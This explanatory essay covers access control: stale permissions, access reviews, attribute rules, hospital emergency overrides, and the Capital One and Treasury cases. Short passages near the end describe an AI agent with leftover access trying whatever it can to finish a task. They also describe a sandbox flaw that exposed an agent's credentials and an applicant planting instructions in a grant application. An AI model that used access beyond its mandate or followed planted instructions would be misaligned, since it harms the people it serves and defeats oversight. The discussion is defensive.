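1. The intruders guessed the password of an account in an old test tenant. (A tenant is one organisation's separate area in Microsoft's cloud.) They tried a few common passwords on a small number of accounts, slowly enough to avoid a lockout. The account had no second login check.
2. From there they took over an old test application that had elevated access to Microsoft's corporate environment.
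3. They created more applications of their own, and a new user account in the corporate environment to approve them.
4. They used the old application to give their new ones a role called full_access_as_app, which opens mailboxes in Microsoft's email service.
5. The new applications logged in and collected the mail.

Microsoft said that the intruders had not exploited a flaw in its products. Once they had the password, they mostly used access that the test application already had. The application was so valuable because it could assign roles, which raises the question of who may edit the access matrix. At the grants office, this would be like finding that a forgotten test program could appoint payment approvers.

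Microsoft did not say when or why the application was given its access. Splunk, which sells security software, judges in *Hunting M365 Invaders* that the access probably predated the attack. The application may have gained its access over the years, as Tan did, or somebody may have given it too much on the first day. Either way, nobody removed the access when the testing ended.

Accounts that belong to programs are prone to this. A personnel database like the German bank's doesn't list them, so no nightly feed will remove them. Tan might notice strange activity on his own account, but a test application has no user who would notice it. The people who set it up may have moved on, and their successors may hesitate to delete something that other systems could depend on. Programs can also have permissions of their own, which aren't limited by any user's access. Microsoft advised defenders to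 look closely at these permissions, and at any privilege attached to an identity that is unknown or no longer in use.

Microsoft's own clean-up suggests how easily unused applications and inactive tenants pile up. By September 2024 it had removed 730,000 unused applications and 5.75 million inactive tenants, according to Dark Reading's *Microsoft Trims Cloud Cyberattack Surface in Security Push*. Microsoft's progress report of April 2025 put the number of tenants removed at 6.3 million, and its *Securing our future* (2026), published in July, put the number of unused applications removed at 1.4 million. Most of these applications presumably had little access worth stealing, but they still had to be checked. Microsoft concluded that such controls last only if they are "continuously validated, not periodically audited".

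### Asking managers to check

Many regulators require periodic checks of access, including those who enforce American rules on company accounts and health records. In an access review, a manager or the owner of an application gets a list of who has which permissions and marks each one to keep or remove. A large organisation may have hundreds of reviewers and hundreds of thousands of permissions to review.

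People often complain that reviewers just approve everything, and the evidence largely supports them. For *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews*, Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues (2024) asked ten specialists what share of permissions in medium-sized and large organisations was excessive. Their average answer was 22.8%. This is an estimate, and several of the specialists were consultants who work on the problem, but reviews remove far less. Kern describes a campaign at a large telecommunications company in which reviewers made 71,464 decisions about 10,891 employees and kept the permission 93.9% of the time. Baumer and colleagues, citing the same study, say that reviewers removed 1.2%. The two figures don't agree (one implies about 4,400 removals and the other about 860), but both removal rates are well below 22.8%.

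Some of the kept permissions were mistakes. The researchers trained a separate model on each reviewer's past decisions and used the models to predict what other reviewers would have decided in the same case. In the part of the data they tested, the method flagged 33 decisions to keep a permission, and the company's experts confirmed that 30 of them were wrong.

Groll (2025) explains why reviewers who are in doubt tend to let people keep their access. Somebody probably approved the permission once, presumably for a reason. People also notice wrongly refused access much sooner than wrongly allowed access, so reviewers are far more likely to be blamed for removing too much than for keeping too much.

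Baumer and colleagues also ran an experiment that removed most of these pressures. They gave 102 students, mainly of business informatics and IT security, a page describing an invented marketing department and asked them to review 160 permissions, half of which were excessive. The 34 students who saw no preselected answer still kept 57.8% of the permissions, and about a fifth of those they kept were excessive. Reviewers seem to lean towards keeping access even when no real colleague can complain.

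The students did cut the excessive share from a half to about a fifth, so a review can help when reviewers know what the jobs involve. Real managers often don't know what a permission with a cryptic name allows, and a better interface may not fix this. Jaferian and colleagues tested a new design against two commercial products with 340 participants. It made reviewers more efficient in five of seven tasks, but more accurate in only one and less accurate in another.

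Another approach is to check which permissions people use and remove the rest. Groll thinks this works well for finding large numbers of leftover permissions. But it can remove a permission that someone needs only for an annual report, and it won't catch an excessive permission that its holder is using, perhaps dishonestly. Many applications don't record usage in enough detail. Laws may also restrict records that let an employer watch people work, and staff representatives may object to them.

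### Permissions that end by themselves

If reviewers approve whatever they are shown, the office could reverse the default, so that a permission ends on a set date unless someone renews it. The closest thing to a controlled test of this is another part of the same experiment, in which one group of 34 students saw "reject" already selected for every permission and another saw "accept".

| | No preselection | "Accept" preselected | "Reject" preselected |
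|---|---|---|---|
| Average removals (80 would be right) | 67.5 | 66.1 | 77.2 |
| Excessive share of what remained | 21.0% | 20.8% | 22.9% |
| Average time in minutes | 26 | 19 | 21 |

Students who started from "reject" removed more permissions, both rightly and wrongly. Their overall accuracy was no better, and the differences in accuracy between the groups were not statistically significant. Two students seem to have accepted whatever default they saw. One kept all 160 permissions and the other removed them all.

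Expiry by default changes what happens when people don't judge at all, but it probably won't make anyone judge better. It helps with leftover access because the mistakes that remain are mostly ones people report. However, the experiment lasted less than half an hour, and its participants faced no consequences from their decisions. In an office, managers asked to renew each permission every three months may also start approving those requests without reading them.

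Expiry works best when the end date is known in advance. Tan was going to cover for Hall for six weeks. If the office had entered the end date when it granted the 18 extra permissions, they would have ended without a review. The same goes for a consultant on a fixed-term contract. A permanent caseworker has no such date, so the German bank's method of following the personnel record makes more sense for her.

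Most field evidence comes from vendors. Multiplier's *How Regular Access Reviews Prevent IT Security Breaches*, a marketing page, claims that one customer, Stavvy, cut its privileged access by 85% after moving to time-limited permissions, and that the system automatically ended more than 1,300 grants of access. The page gives no comparison group and no count of the interruptions this caused, so the figure shows mainly that a company can make such a cut. Interruptions could be serious for programs. If the permission behind the grants office's nightly payment run expires on a Friday, no applicant gets paid over the weekend, so an administrator has good reason to set that permission never to expire.

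### The agent's turn

Suppose the grants office has a backlog in the spring, and an administrator lets the AI agent, which normally only drafts decisions, issue simple refusals by itself. She intends this to last a month but doesn't enter an end date. The agent has no entry in the personnel database and no manager who will move it to another team, so it is in the same position as Microsoft's test application, except that it is active all day. Tan may have forgotten that he can still approve payments, but an agent looking for a way to finish a task may well try whatever it has access to.

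It is hard to find sound measurements of how much unneeded access AI agents have. Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, reports a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Seventy percent said they let AI take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. While 84% said they could see how AI systems reach their data, only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. When asked for their two main controls on AI, respondents were least likely to choose defining what an agent may do. The survey is weaker evidence than the government audits because it measures what managers believe about their systems and appears to come from Illumio, a company that sells security software.

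Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio told Zorz that organisations find it hard to say in advance what a new agent should be allowed to do and don't want to break something useful, so they plan to restrict it once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes". His explanation also fits Tan's case.

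## Hospital records: rules based on attributes, and emergency override

The 2008 critic of the role-based model wanted a doctor to see a chart only if she was that patient's attending doctor. Suppose a hospital has 300 doctors and 20,000 patients a year, and three doctors treat each patient. If the Doctor role includes permission to read charts, it allows 300 × 20,000 = 6 million doctor-chart pairs. The hospital needs only 3 × 20,000 = 60,000 of them, or 1%.

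The hospital could instead create a role for every patient, such as "attending doctor of patient 8114", with three members and access to one chart. That gives the right access, but it requires 20,000 roles a year, and somebody has to add the members to each one on admission and remove them afterwards. The German bank avoided creating a role for every branch by comparing the adviser's branch with the account's. Attribute-based access control (ABAC) generalizes that comparison.

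### Rules made of facts

*Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014) gives NIST's definition of ABAC. An attribute is a name with a value, such as department = cardiology. For each request, the system tests the attributes of the user, the object and the circumstances (time, place, current threat level) against rules for the requested operation. In the guide's example, nurse practitioners in the cardiology department may view the records of heart patients. A new nurse practitioner gets access as soon as her attributes are correct, without anyone editing the rule or the records. Hu and colleagues regard the older methods as roughly special cases of ABAC, since an access-control list tests one attribute, identity, and RBAC tests another, the role.

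A rule is a Boolean function, meaning that it returns either true or false. Let u be the user, o the object, a the action and e the circumstances. The invented hospital's rule for reading charts could be:

```
permit(u, o, a, e) =
    a = read
    and o.type = chart
    and u.profession = doctor
    and u.licence_expires ≥ e.date
    and u.id ∈ o.attending_doctors
    and (o.discharged = none or e.date ≤ o.discharged + 14 days)
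    and u.id ∉ o.blocked_users
```

The fifth condition is the one the critic wanted. The sixth gives doctors two weeks after discharge to finish their paperwork, and the last lets a patient block a particular doctor, such as a neighbour. The hospital already needs a list of attending doctors for clinical reasons, so nobody has to keep a second list for access control.

The grants office can use the same method to let staff cover for an absent colleague, which neither of the role standard's separation rules handled well. Suppose Novak is away from 3 to 28 August and Ruiz stands in for him, for payments of up to €5,000:

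```
permit(u, o, a, e) =
    a = approve
    and o.type = payment order
    and u.acting_as = approver
    and u.acting_from ≤ e.date ≤ u.acting_until
    and o.amount ≤ u.ceiling
    and o.decision = issued
    and u.id ≠ o.decided_by
```

| Ruiz's request | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 12 August, order 502, €4,800, a colleague's case | permit | every condition holds |
| 12 August, order 417, €4,200, her own case | refuse | she decided the application |
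| 12 August, order 530, €6,000, a colleague's case | refuse | the amount is above her ceiling |
| 29 August, order 544, €900, a colleague's case | refuse | her dates have passed |

The authority ends automatically on 28 August. The rule also blocks any payment made before a decision exists, which the role standard left to the office. But it checks each order separately, so Ruiz could approve two orders of €4,000 for the same applicant. To prevent that, the office needs another attribute for the total already paid to the applicant, and somebody has to keep it correct.

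Hu and colleagues point out that one person can have several sets of attributes. Their example is a woman who works as a gate guard for one company during the week and as a shift manager for another at weekends. She is still a trained guard on Saturday, but she has no authority to act as one. This is close to the distinction between an office and its holder. The rule doesn't determine who fills in acting_as, the dates and the ceiling. If Hall can edit those values, she can make anyone an approver without changing the rule.

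### Where the decision happens

ABAC systems usually separate the component that decides from the component that blocks. When a doctor clicks on a chart:

1. The enforcement point, which sits in front of the records, holds the request and sends it to the decision point.
2. A third component collects the attributes, for example the licence date from the personnel database and the attending doctors from the admissions system.
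3. The decision point evaluates the rule and returns "permit" or "deny".
4. The enforcement point opens the chart or refuses.

One decision point can serve many applications, so a hospital that shortens the two-week period changes it once. Hu and colleagues warn that with lists or roles, it may be hard to find every place that needs the change. Every route to the records must pass through an enforcement point, because the rule has no effect on a researcher who can query the database directly. Hu and colleagues also allow the user to be a program, provided it acts for a person or organisation, so the decision and enforcement points could check each of an AI agent's actions.

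### Who is treating whom

"Attending" describes a link between a doctor and a patient rather than a property of either. Relationship-based access control stores such links directly, for example as (Dr X, attends, patient Y), and grants access if a suitable chain of links connects the person to the object. A nurse might have access to a chart because she and the patient are both linked to ward 3. If the patient moves to ward 5, a clerk changes one link, and the nurses on ward 3 lose access while those on ward 5 gain it. Social networks made the approach popular, since access there depends on who is friends with whom. An ABAC rule can test the same links if the hospital stores them as attributes, so the two methods overlap considerably.

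Norway's national standard for electronic patient records has similarly tied access to decisions about a patient's care since 2001, as Hystad (2014) explains in the master's thesis *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal*. In the standard's own example, a surgeon operates on Per Spellmann and records a decision to check him a year later. A different doctor carries out the check and can open the chart because the recorded decision gives access to whoever is assigned the task.

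### What goes wrong with attributes

An access rule depends on the accuracy of the facts it tests. *Styring og kontroll av tilgang til helseopplysninger i elektroniske pasientjournaler*, a report by Norway's national audit office (Riksrevisjonen), examined four large hospital trusts. In April and May 2014, auditors watched staff use the records systems in 16 departments. At the northern trust, general doctors were supposed to lose normal access 30 days after a patient's last contact with them, but the auditors found a psychiatric record still open to such a doctor about five months after that contact. All four trusts cut off access when an employee's pay stopped. None had a routine for employees who moved to another department, so a rule that tests an employee's department would continue to use the old one.

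Attributes can also describe the wrong person. In two of the four trusts, staff had borrowed each other's user names and passwords, so the system checked the attributes of the account's owner instead of those of the person using it.

Hu and colleagues suggest storing information about the attributes, such as how fresh a value is and how far to trust its source, and using it in access decisions. But someone must choose what happens when a value is old. A bank can refuse access, but a hospital that refuses a doctor because a clerk was slow to update a value may hurt the patient.

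The rules are also hard to check. With 20 yes-or-no attributes there are 2^20, or about a million, possible combinations. Hu and colleagues present this as a strength because it lets an organisation write precise policies, but a reviewer has to work out what the rules do in every combination. Several rules may apply to the same request and conflict, so the system needs another rule to decide which takes precedence. In *A Case Study in Access Control Requirements for a Health Information System*, Evered and Bogeholz (2004) tried to give everyone in one small, real system only the access they needed, and found that even there the constraints became very complex.

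The hardest question for ABAC is who can open a given record, which can be read at a glance from an access-control list. The hospital has to run the rule for every employee. A computer can do this quickly, but the result holds only for that moment. Nobody can be sure who will be able to open the record next Tuesday, because that depends on Tuesday's admissions, transfers and duty rosters. A full answer would also include everyone who can change those facts. An auditor who wants to know in advance that no former director can open a record would get a clearer answer from a list.

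### Why hospitals allow exceptions

Suppose a patient collapses in a corridor and the nearest doctor, who has never met him, needs to know his allergies. The rule above would deny her access to his chart. An emergency override lets her open it anyway after stating a reason, and the system logs what she did. Engineers often call this "breaking the glass", after the glass on fire alarms.

Rostad's doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), argues that care is too unpredictable for strict rules, and that in a crisis a clinician's need for information outweighs the patient's privacy. As Hystad summarises the argument, most safety-critical systems refuse access when in doubt, but a health system should allow it. In a 2008 survey of 395 Norwegian doctors, medical secretaries and radiographers, which Hystad cites, 26.5% said that missing access had prevented them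 from doing part of their work. The survey did not measure injuries to patients, though obstructed work could plausibly lead to them.

Norwegian record systems have two kinds of override. One covers legitimate but unforeseen needs, such as a colleague phoning for advice about a patient on another ward. The other is for real emergencies and usually has stricter conditions. The main Norwegian vendor, DIPS, calls them green-light and blue-light access, and other systems use other names. The health-sector guidance *Fact sheet 14 Access control* requires staff to document the reason for each blue-light access and the organisation to follow up each one as a deviation from normal procedure.

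### How the exception became routine

Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, analysed the access logs of a hospital record system that relied heavily on overrides. They concluded that staff used overrides too often and too widely for them to count as exceptions. Many of the reasons staff gave came from a ready-made menu or explained nothing, and the log was too large to check for misuse.

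Hystad gives figures from Rostad's 2009 thesis for eight hospitals in central Norway over one month. Staff used the everyday "green-light" override 54,096 times, or 17% of all lookups, and the emergency "blue-light" override 67 times, or 0.07%. These percentages can't be shares of the same total, because the first implies about 318,000 lookups and the second about 96,000. A later paper, *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, describes a Norwegian study in which staff opened about half of 100,000 patients' records by override. The figures would fit if 54,096 and 67 were numbers of patients (54% and 0.07% of 100,000) and the 17% were a share of lookups, but this is a guess. Either way, staff used the green-light override about 800 times as often as the blue-light one.

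A 2008 project at Rikshospitalet in Oslo found a similar share, with overrides accounting for about 15% of all the documents staff opened. A third of the heaviest users didn't deliberately choose a reason for the override from the menu. Of the 17 frequent users the project interviewed, about half found the procedure irritating and the rest said you get used to it.

Most of these overrides were probably for ordinary work. Patients move between wards, diagnoses change, and doctors ask each other for help, but the access rules mostly followed the organisation chart. Rostad and Edsberg thought designers could use the informative reasons in the log to decide which needs to build into the normal rules. Norway's care-based rules were meant to do roughly that, but Hystad's 2014 survey of users and administrators found that staff still depended heavily on overrides.

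Hospitals can reduce overrides by widening normal access, but the rules then restrict staff less. Sørlandet hospital introduced the care-based rules in 2012 and gave staff more access than it had planned, partly because they found constant overrides cumbersome. A low number of overrides can therefore mean either that the rules fit the work or that they hardly restrict anyone. Riksrevisjonen found that two of the four trusts it examined, Oslo and St. Olavs in Trondheim, didn't use blue-light access at all. But St. Olavs let a great many of its staff use green-light access, including nurses who could open psychiatric records from a general ward.

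The grants office has a much weaker case for an override than a hospital does. A late payment is seldom dangerous, and an applicant can usually wait until another approver is free. An override for the AI agent would be especially hard to justify, because the tedium of typing a reason partly restrains a person, while the agent could write a plausible one every time with almost no effort.

### What checking afterwards achieved

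An override moves the control from before access to after it, so its safety depends on somebody reading the log. At five minutes an entry, reviewing 54,096 entries would take about 4,500 hours, or 28 people working full time for that month. The 67 emergency entries would take less than six hours. Bergen's hospital trust reviewed its blue-light log every month, and told Riksrevisjonen that its other checks were sporadic.

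The other trusts did little log checking. Oslo's staff looked up records more than 100 million times a year, and the trust checked mainly the logs of well-known people and of patients who complained. The northern trust made 45 log checks in three years, and St. Olavs estimated about ten a year. None of the 16 departments checked the logs on its own initiative, and most didn't know how to get hold of them. In all four trusts, the system accepted any word, or even a single character, as the reason for an override, so a reviewer often had nothing to check the access against. At the northern trust, one person's green-light override also opened the record for 24 hours to other staff, who didn't have to give a reason.

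Review led to some discipline. The northern trust recorded 22 breaches involving patient records from 2011 to 2013, dismissed two people and gave nine written warnings. But all four trusts told the auditors that their log checks were not suited to finding staff who snooped. In the 2008 survey, 17.6% of respondents admitted reading a record at least once without a professional reason.

Software can narrow the search for misuse. In a pilot at Oslo University Hospital that ended in 2012, a program scored about 7.3 million lookups against eight suspicious patterns. It gave 150 lookups an especially high score, and clinic managers followed up 29 of those. That is a manageable number, but a follow-up isn't proof of misuse, and the program could find only the patterns its designers had thought of.

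Logging also discourages people from reading records, sometimes including ones they should read. In the 2008 survey, 5.1% said that knowing the log would show it had at least once kept them from reading something they should have read. In a later survey of 264 staff at Oslo University Hospital, 14.7% at least partly agreed that this had happened to them.

St. Olavs told the auditors that it had uncovered snooping through specific suspicions and tips from patients. Patients can now do some of this checking themselves, because the national health portal shows them which hospital employees have opened their record (Helsenorge, *Patient records*). A patient may not know whether an employee she has never heard of had a good reason to open it, but she will recognise the name of her former husband. The grants office could offer applicants a similar list.

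## Capital One, 2019: a cloud role used by an intruder

Staff at two of the Norwegian hospital trusts borrowed each other's passwords, so the records system checked the wrong person's permissions. Cloud services routinely use a controlled kind of borrowing. A company that rents computers from a provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) may run hundreds of programs there. Because a permanent password stored in a program's files is easy to steal, the program instead takes on a role for a few hours at a time, which engineers call assuming the role.

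### A role without members

In the NIST model, an administrator lists a role's members in advance. A cloud role has two policies instead. The trust policy names the people, programs or companies that may assume the role, and the permission policy lists what the role may do. Suppose the grants office moves its nightly payment run to a rented server and creates a role called Payment Runner:

1. The trust policy names the payment server. The permission policy allows reading approved payment orders and sending them to the bank.
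2. Each evening the server asks to assume the role. The provider checks the trust policy and issues a temporary credential, a secret string of characters that works for, say, six hours.
3. The server attaches the credential to every request. The provider checks that it is genuine and unexpired, and that the permission policy allows the request.
4. After six hours the credential stops working, and the server has to ask for another.

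In symbols, let T(r) be the set of principals that role r trusts and P(r) the set of operations on objects that it permits. A caller c receives a credential k for role r if

c ∈ T(r).

The credential carries its role, r_k, and its expiry time, e_k. When somebody presents k at time t to perform operation op on object ob, the provider allows it if

k is genuine, t < e_k, and (op, ob) ∈ P(r_k).

The caller c appears in the rule for issuing credentials but not in the rule for using them. A plain temporary credential therefore works for anyone who holds it.

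Trust policies can also fail, as when a vendor that holds roles at many companies is tricked into using one customer's role on behalf of another customer. At Capital One, though, the intended server seems to have assumed the role, and an intruder then used the credential.

### How the intruder got in

Capital One, a large American bank, kept its credit card applications on AWS. Paige Thompson, an engineer who had worked on Amazon's storage service, stole them. According to the federal appeals court opinion in *United States of America v. Paige A. Thompson* (Ninth Circuit, 2025), she began breaking into AWS customers' accounts more than two years after leaving Amazon. The court describes her as searching from outside for customers with weak defences, rather than using leftover access from her old job.

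The FBI agent Joel Martini reconstructed the theft from the bank's logs in *Complaint for Violation of 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(2)* (2019). A misconfigured firewall let outside commands reach one of the bank's servers, and through that server Thompson obtained credentials for a role whose name ended in "WAF-Role". WAF usually stands for web application firewall, a filter that screens traffic to a website, so the role presumably served one. But the role also had permission to list the bank's more than 700 storage folders and to read some that held credit card applications.

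She copied the data on 22 and 23 March 2019. Capital One (2019) estimated that the theft affected about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada. Most of the data came from applications made between 2005 and early 2019 and included names, addresses, dates of birth and incomes. It also included about 140,000 US Social Security numbers, 80,000 bank account numbers and a million Canadian Social Insurance Numbers. In January 2021 Capital One found about 4,700 more people whose Social Security numbers were in the stolen files.

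The bank had encrypted the data, but it acknowledged that the intruder's access "also enabled the decrypting of data". Encryption of this kind protects data on a stolen disk but does little against someone the system treats as an authorised reader. Capital One had also replaced most Social Security numbers with generated substitutes, using a different method and different keys, and those numbers stayed safe. The role evidently allowed the intruder to decrypt data but not to reverse the substitution.

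Capital One learned of the theft on 17 July, 117 days after the copying began, when a security professional outside the company emailed the address it keeps for security reports. Thompson had posted a file about the theft online and sent this person messages about it. Capital One confirmed the intrusion two days later, and the FBI arrested Thompson later that month.

### Penalties and sentences

In August 2020 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, fined Capital One $80 million. The OCC's *Consent Order* (2020) found that the bank had not properly assessed the risks before it moved to the cloud in about 2015, that its internal auditors had missed numerous weaknesses, and that its board had not held managers to account for some of the weaknesses the auditors did raise. Capital One neither admitted nor denied the findings. The order doesn't mention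 the theft or the role's permissions, but the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *OCC Imposes $80 Million Penalty in Connection With Bank Data Breach* (2020) calls the fine the first significant penalty against a bank in connection with a data breach.

Customers filed more than 60 lawsuits against Capital One and Amazon. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Order and Judgment Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2022) ended the combined case, which covered about 98 million people. The settlement was worth $190 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Counsel in Capital One Data Breach Suit Awarded $53.2 Million* (2022).

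A jury convicted Thompson in June 2022 of wire fraud and six counts of computer fraud and abuse. The federal guidelines range was 168 to 210 months in prison, and prosecutors asked for 84. The judge, Robert Lasnik, sentenced her to the roughly 100 days she had already served and five years of probation, and ordered her to repay more than $40 million. In March 2025 the Ninth Circuit threw out the sentence by two votes to one, holding that Lasnik had given too much weight to her personal history. The dissenting judge thought the majority was substituting its own view for Lasnik's. According to CyberScoop's *Court reimposes original sentence for Capital One hacker*, Lasnik then imposed essentially the same sentence, with the same repayment order.

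### What the credential proved

The original charge was that Thompson had "intentionally accessed a computer without authorization". Yet AWS had accepted her requests, because the credential was genuine and the role had the necessary permissions. The legal question is whether the owner allowed this person in, but AWS could check only what she presented, which did not show who she was or why she wanted the data.

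The second weakness was how much the role could access. Stephen Schmidt, Amazon's security chief, told Senator Ron Wyden in a letter that Capital One had set permissions "likely broader than intended", according to CRN's trade news report *Senators Urge FTC Probe On ‘Defective’ AWS Cloud Services In Capital One*. Amazon had an interest in blaming its customer, but the bank's logs fit his explanation. Martini reports that the role did not normally list folders, and that between 1 January and 20 July it opened one of the stolen files only once, on the day Thompson copied it. A review of which permissions the role used would probably have flagged the listing permission as unnecessary.

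Wyden and Senator Elizabeth Warren partly blamed Amazon. The attack probably relied on server-side request forgery, in which an outsider gets a server to send a request on his behalf. The senators wrote that Google had built in protection against this in 2013 and Microsoft in 2017, but Amazon had not. They asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate. Amazon called their letter baseless and said an intruder with that much access could have used other methods. Both sides may be right, since making the credential harder to steal and limiting what it could do would each have helped.

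Thompson's other victims suggest how much permissions matter. According to the Ninth Circuit, she obtained the credentials of at least 200 organisations and took data from at least 30, downloading it where the credentials allowed. Narrower roles may have protected some of the rest, though others may have had nothing she wanted. Where credentials let her create new servers, she used the servers to mine cryptocurrency at the customer's expense.

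The third weakness was Capital One's log, which showed what the role had done and the network addresses the requests came from, but those addresses belonged to services that hide their users. The FBI identified Thompson mostly from what she had put online herself. The web address of the posted file contained her full name, and the linked pages included her résumé. A vet's estimate that she posted in a chat group had the same home address as the résumé. Thompson also deleted traces of her mining from some victims' logs, and a log is much less useful if the role it records can edit it.

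### What each repair would have changed

Shorter credential lifetimes bring the expiry time e_k forward. If a way in stays open for W hours and each credential lasts L hours, an intruder can use the role for up to W + L hours. At Capital One, W was at least 117 days, or 2,808 hours. Cutting L from 12 hours to 1 would have reduced the total from 2,820 hours to 2,809, or 0.4%, because Thompson could have fetched a new credential whenever one expired. The bank confirmed in July that her method for obtaining one still worked. Short lifetimes help much more when a credential leaks once, for instance because someone pastes it into an email. W is then close to zero, and the same change removes 92% of the exposure.

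Binding a credential to a machine adds the condition that requests using it must come from the machine that received it. This would have blocked the requests that Martini describes, which came from anonymising services rather than the bank's servers. The attack might still have succeeded, because the firewall's misconfiguration let outsiders run commands on the server, and a request sent from there would have come from the right machine.

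A narrower role shrinks P(r), so it limits the damage however the thief got the credential and wherever she uses it. Narrowing the role would probably have helped Capital One more than any other repair, since a firewall has little need to read credit card applications. But a program that assesses applications has to read them, so an intruder who captures its credential can read them too. The bank could still give that program this month's applications and deny it access to those from 2005.

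None of these repairs makes the rule check who is using the role or why. Someone who takes over the right machine and uses a narrow role before its credentials expire passes every check, and the log attributes the work to the role. For roles that people assume, a company can improve the log by requiring each person to log in individually and recording her name with the session, though a thief who takes over her session will then appear under her name. A role used by a program may have no person to record.

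### Credentials inside an agent's tools

AI agents often need such roles to do their work. *A Package Name Was All It Took to Reach an AI* (Smith, 2026) reports a flaw in Amazon's toolkit for building agents. The toolkit lets an agent run code in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain mistakes. Customers can attach a role to the sandbox so that the code can reach their data. Sergio Garcia, a researcher at the security company BeyondTrust, found that a specially written software package name could make the sandbox run an attacker's commands. If a role was attached, those commands could obtain its temporary credentials.

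Amazon fixed the flaw in April 2026, Garcia bypassed the fix, and Amazon released a stronger one in July. This was a researcher's demonstration, and Smith's article describes no actual theft. Garcia said an agent's credentials are "only as safe as the smallest piece of untrusted input that reaches it". An analyst Smith quotes said the sandbox itself held. An attacker's potential gain depended on the attached role, so customers who had attached no role, or a narrow one, had much less to lose.

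Binding a credential to a machine protects an agent less well than it protects an ordinary server. If an applicant plants an instruction in a grant application and the agent follows it, the agent uses its own credential on its own machine, so the applicant doesn't have to steal the credential.

### A message from the director's account

Suppose the grants office's agent receives an instruction from Hall's account to prepare a payment order for €40,000. For this to count as the director's instruction, Hall must have sent it, she must still be the director, and the instruction must fall within a director's powers. A valid credential is evidence for the first condition, weaker evidence for the second, and almost none for the third.

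| What happened | Credential accepted? | The director's instruction? | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall sent it at her desk | yes | yes | |
| A thief copied her session to another computer | yes | no | binding the credential to her computer |
| A visitor used her unlocked computer | yes | no | a fingerprint check before large payments |
| Hall resigned at noon, and her session runs until five | yes | no | ending the session when her role ends |
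| Hall wants the money for her cousin | yes | no, she is misusing the post | a second person's approval |
| Her successor sent it before her account was ready | no | yes | setting up the account before the handover |

A strict credential check would wrongly reject the successor, who holds the office but can't prove it to the agent, and wrongly accept the thief, who has the credentials but doesn't hold the office.

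A person still has to approve the €40,000 order, which limits the damage, but only if that person treats it as a request that came through Hall's account. If Novak sees "ordered by the director" on his screen, he may approve it, assuming that somebody has already checked.

When an instruction would be hard to undo, the agent can wait to act until Hall confirms it by another route, such as a phone call to a number the office already has on file. A reply from the same account is not enough, because whoever sent the first message could also send the reply. Calling Hall about each of the 1,000 applications would be impractical, so the office would have to set a threshold for when to call, and a patient thief could stay below it.

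If the agent does everything under its Drafter role, the log entry for the payment order will show Drafter whether the request came from Ruiz, from Hall's account or from text in an application. The office can have its software record the source of each request next to the role, in a log that the agent can't edit. The entry should record only what the office knows, for example that the request came at 9.02 from a session opened with Hall's password.

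## United States agencies, 2025: who decides who holds a role

The Capital One intruder used a role nobody had meant to give her. In 2025, officials deliberately gave staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) access to federal records, and lawsuits followed over whether the officials had the right to. An access system can't be used to settle that question, because the officials supply its list of who holds each role.

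### The people who edit the list

Every role system needs somebody to add and remove members. Many products give this job to an administrative role, whose permissions apply to the access records. Suppose the grants office has one called Access Manager, held by an employee named Weiss. Let M be the set of pairs (a, r) where members of administrative role a may change who belongs to role r. If M contains (Access Manager, Approver), Weiss can make anyone an approver.

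The cousin then logs in, activates the Approver role and releases a payment. He meets all three of Ferraiolo and Kuhn's rules. The system checks whether the membership table lists him as an Approver, but not whether Weiss should have added him.

This makes the rules for administrators the weakest part of a role system. One wrong entry gives someone everything the role can do, and every later check accepts it. If Hall can dismiss Weiss and appoint somebody more obliging, she may have even more power than Weiss without appearing in M. The office could use separation of duty to require two people to agree on each new approver, but Hall could replace both of them. The German bank split control over access among several departments, which hinders one dishonest administrator but not a board that can replace the heads of those departments. However many layers an office adds, the person at the top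 gets their authority from an appointment or a law, not from the software.

### The Treasury's payment systems

On 20 January 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that renamed a White House technology unit the US DOGE Service. He told agency heads to set up DOGE teams and to give the service prompt access to all unclassified records and computer systems, as far as the law allowed.

The Treasury's Bureau of the Fiscal Service makes most federal payments, nearly 1.3 billion of them in fiscal year 2025, worth more than $6 trillion. *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, reconstructs who got into the bureau's systems. Treasury appointed two DOGE employees in January 2025. GAO doesn't name them, but court filings identify them as Tom Krause, a software executive, and Marko Elez, who reported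 to him. The team wanted access for two projects, one to study how payments flow through the bureau and one to pick out foreign aid payments for the State Department to review.

Someone requests access by filing a ticket, the system's managers and security officers approve it, and an administrator makes the change. Elez's access ended when he resigned on 6 February.

| System | Purpose | Access from | Data | Copy of source code |
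|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Standard Application for Payments | lets recipients withdraw grants | 28 January | none | yes |
| Payment Automation Manager | checks payments and prepares them for sending | 31 January | read | yes |
| Secure Payment System | lets agencies certify and submit payments | 31 January | read and write for a day, then read | yes |
| Central Accounting Reporting System | produces payment reports | 3 February | read, without personal data | no |

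The write access was a mistake. Treasury officials told GAO that the requester had changed the ticket several times between "read-only" and "read/write", which confused the administrator. The last entry before approval was "read/write", and the administrator apparently followed it. The bureau corrected the error the next day. Elez first received login details on 5 February, so he could not have used the write access, and bureau officials didn't think he knew about it.

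According to Deccan Herald's *A Musk ally was accidentally given broad access to sensitive Treasury data*, Joseph Gioeli, a senior official at the bureau, swore in February 2025 that the error happened on 5 February and that staff found it the next day. GAO, which worked from the account's logs, and the Treasury's inspector general both date the error to 31 January, so the earlier date is probably right.

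So for about a day, the account could have changed payment amounts. An agency normally needs two people in different roles to submit a payment, one to enter it and one to certify it, according to the Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Fiscal Service's Sensitive Payment Systems' Controls are Generally Adequate but Weaknesses and Deficiencies Exist* (2026). But the mistaken permission was for the database behind the application, where that rule may not have applied.

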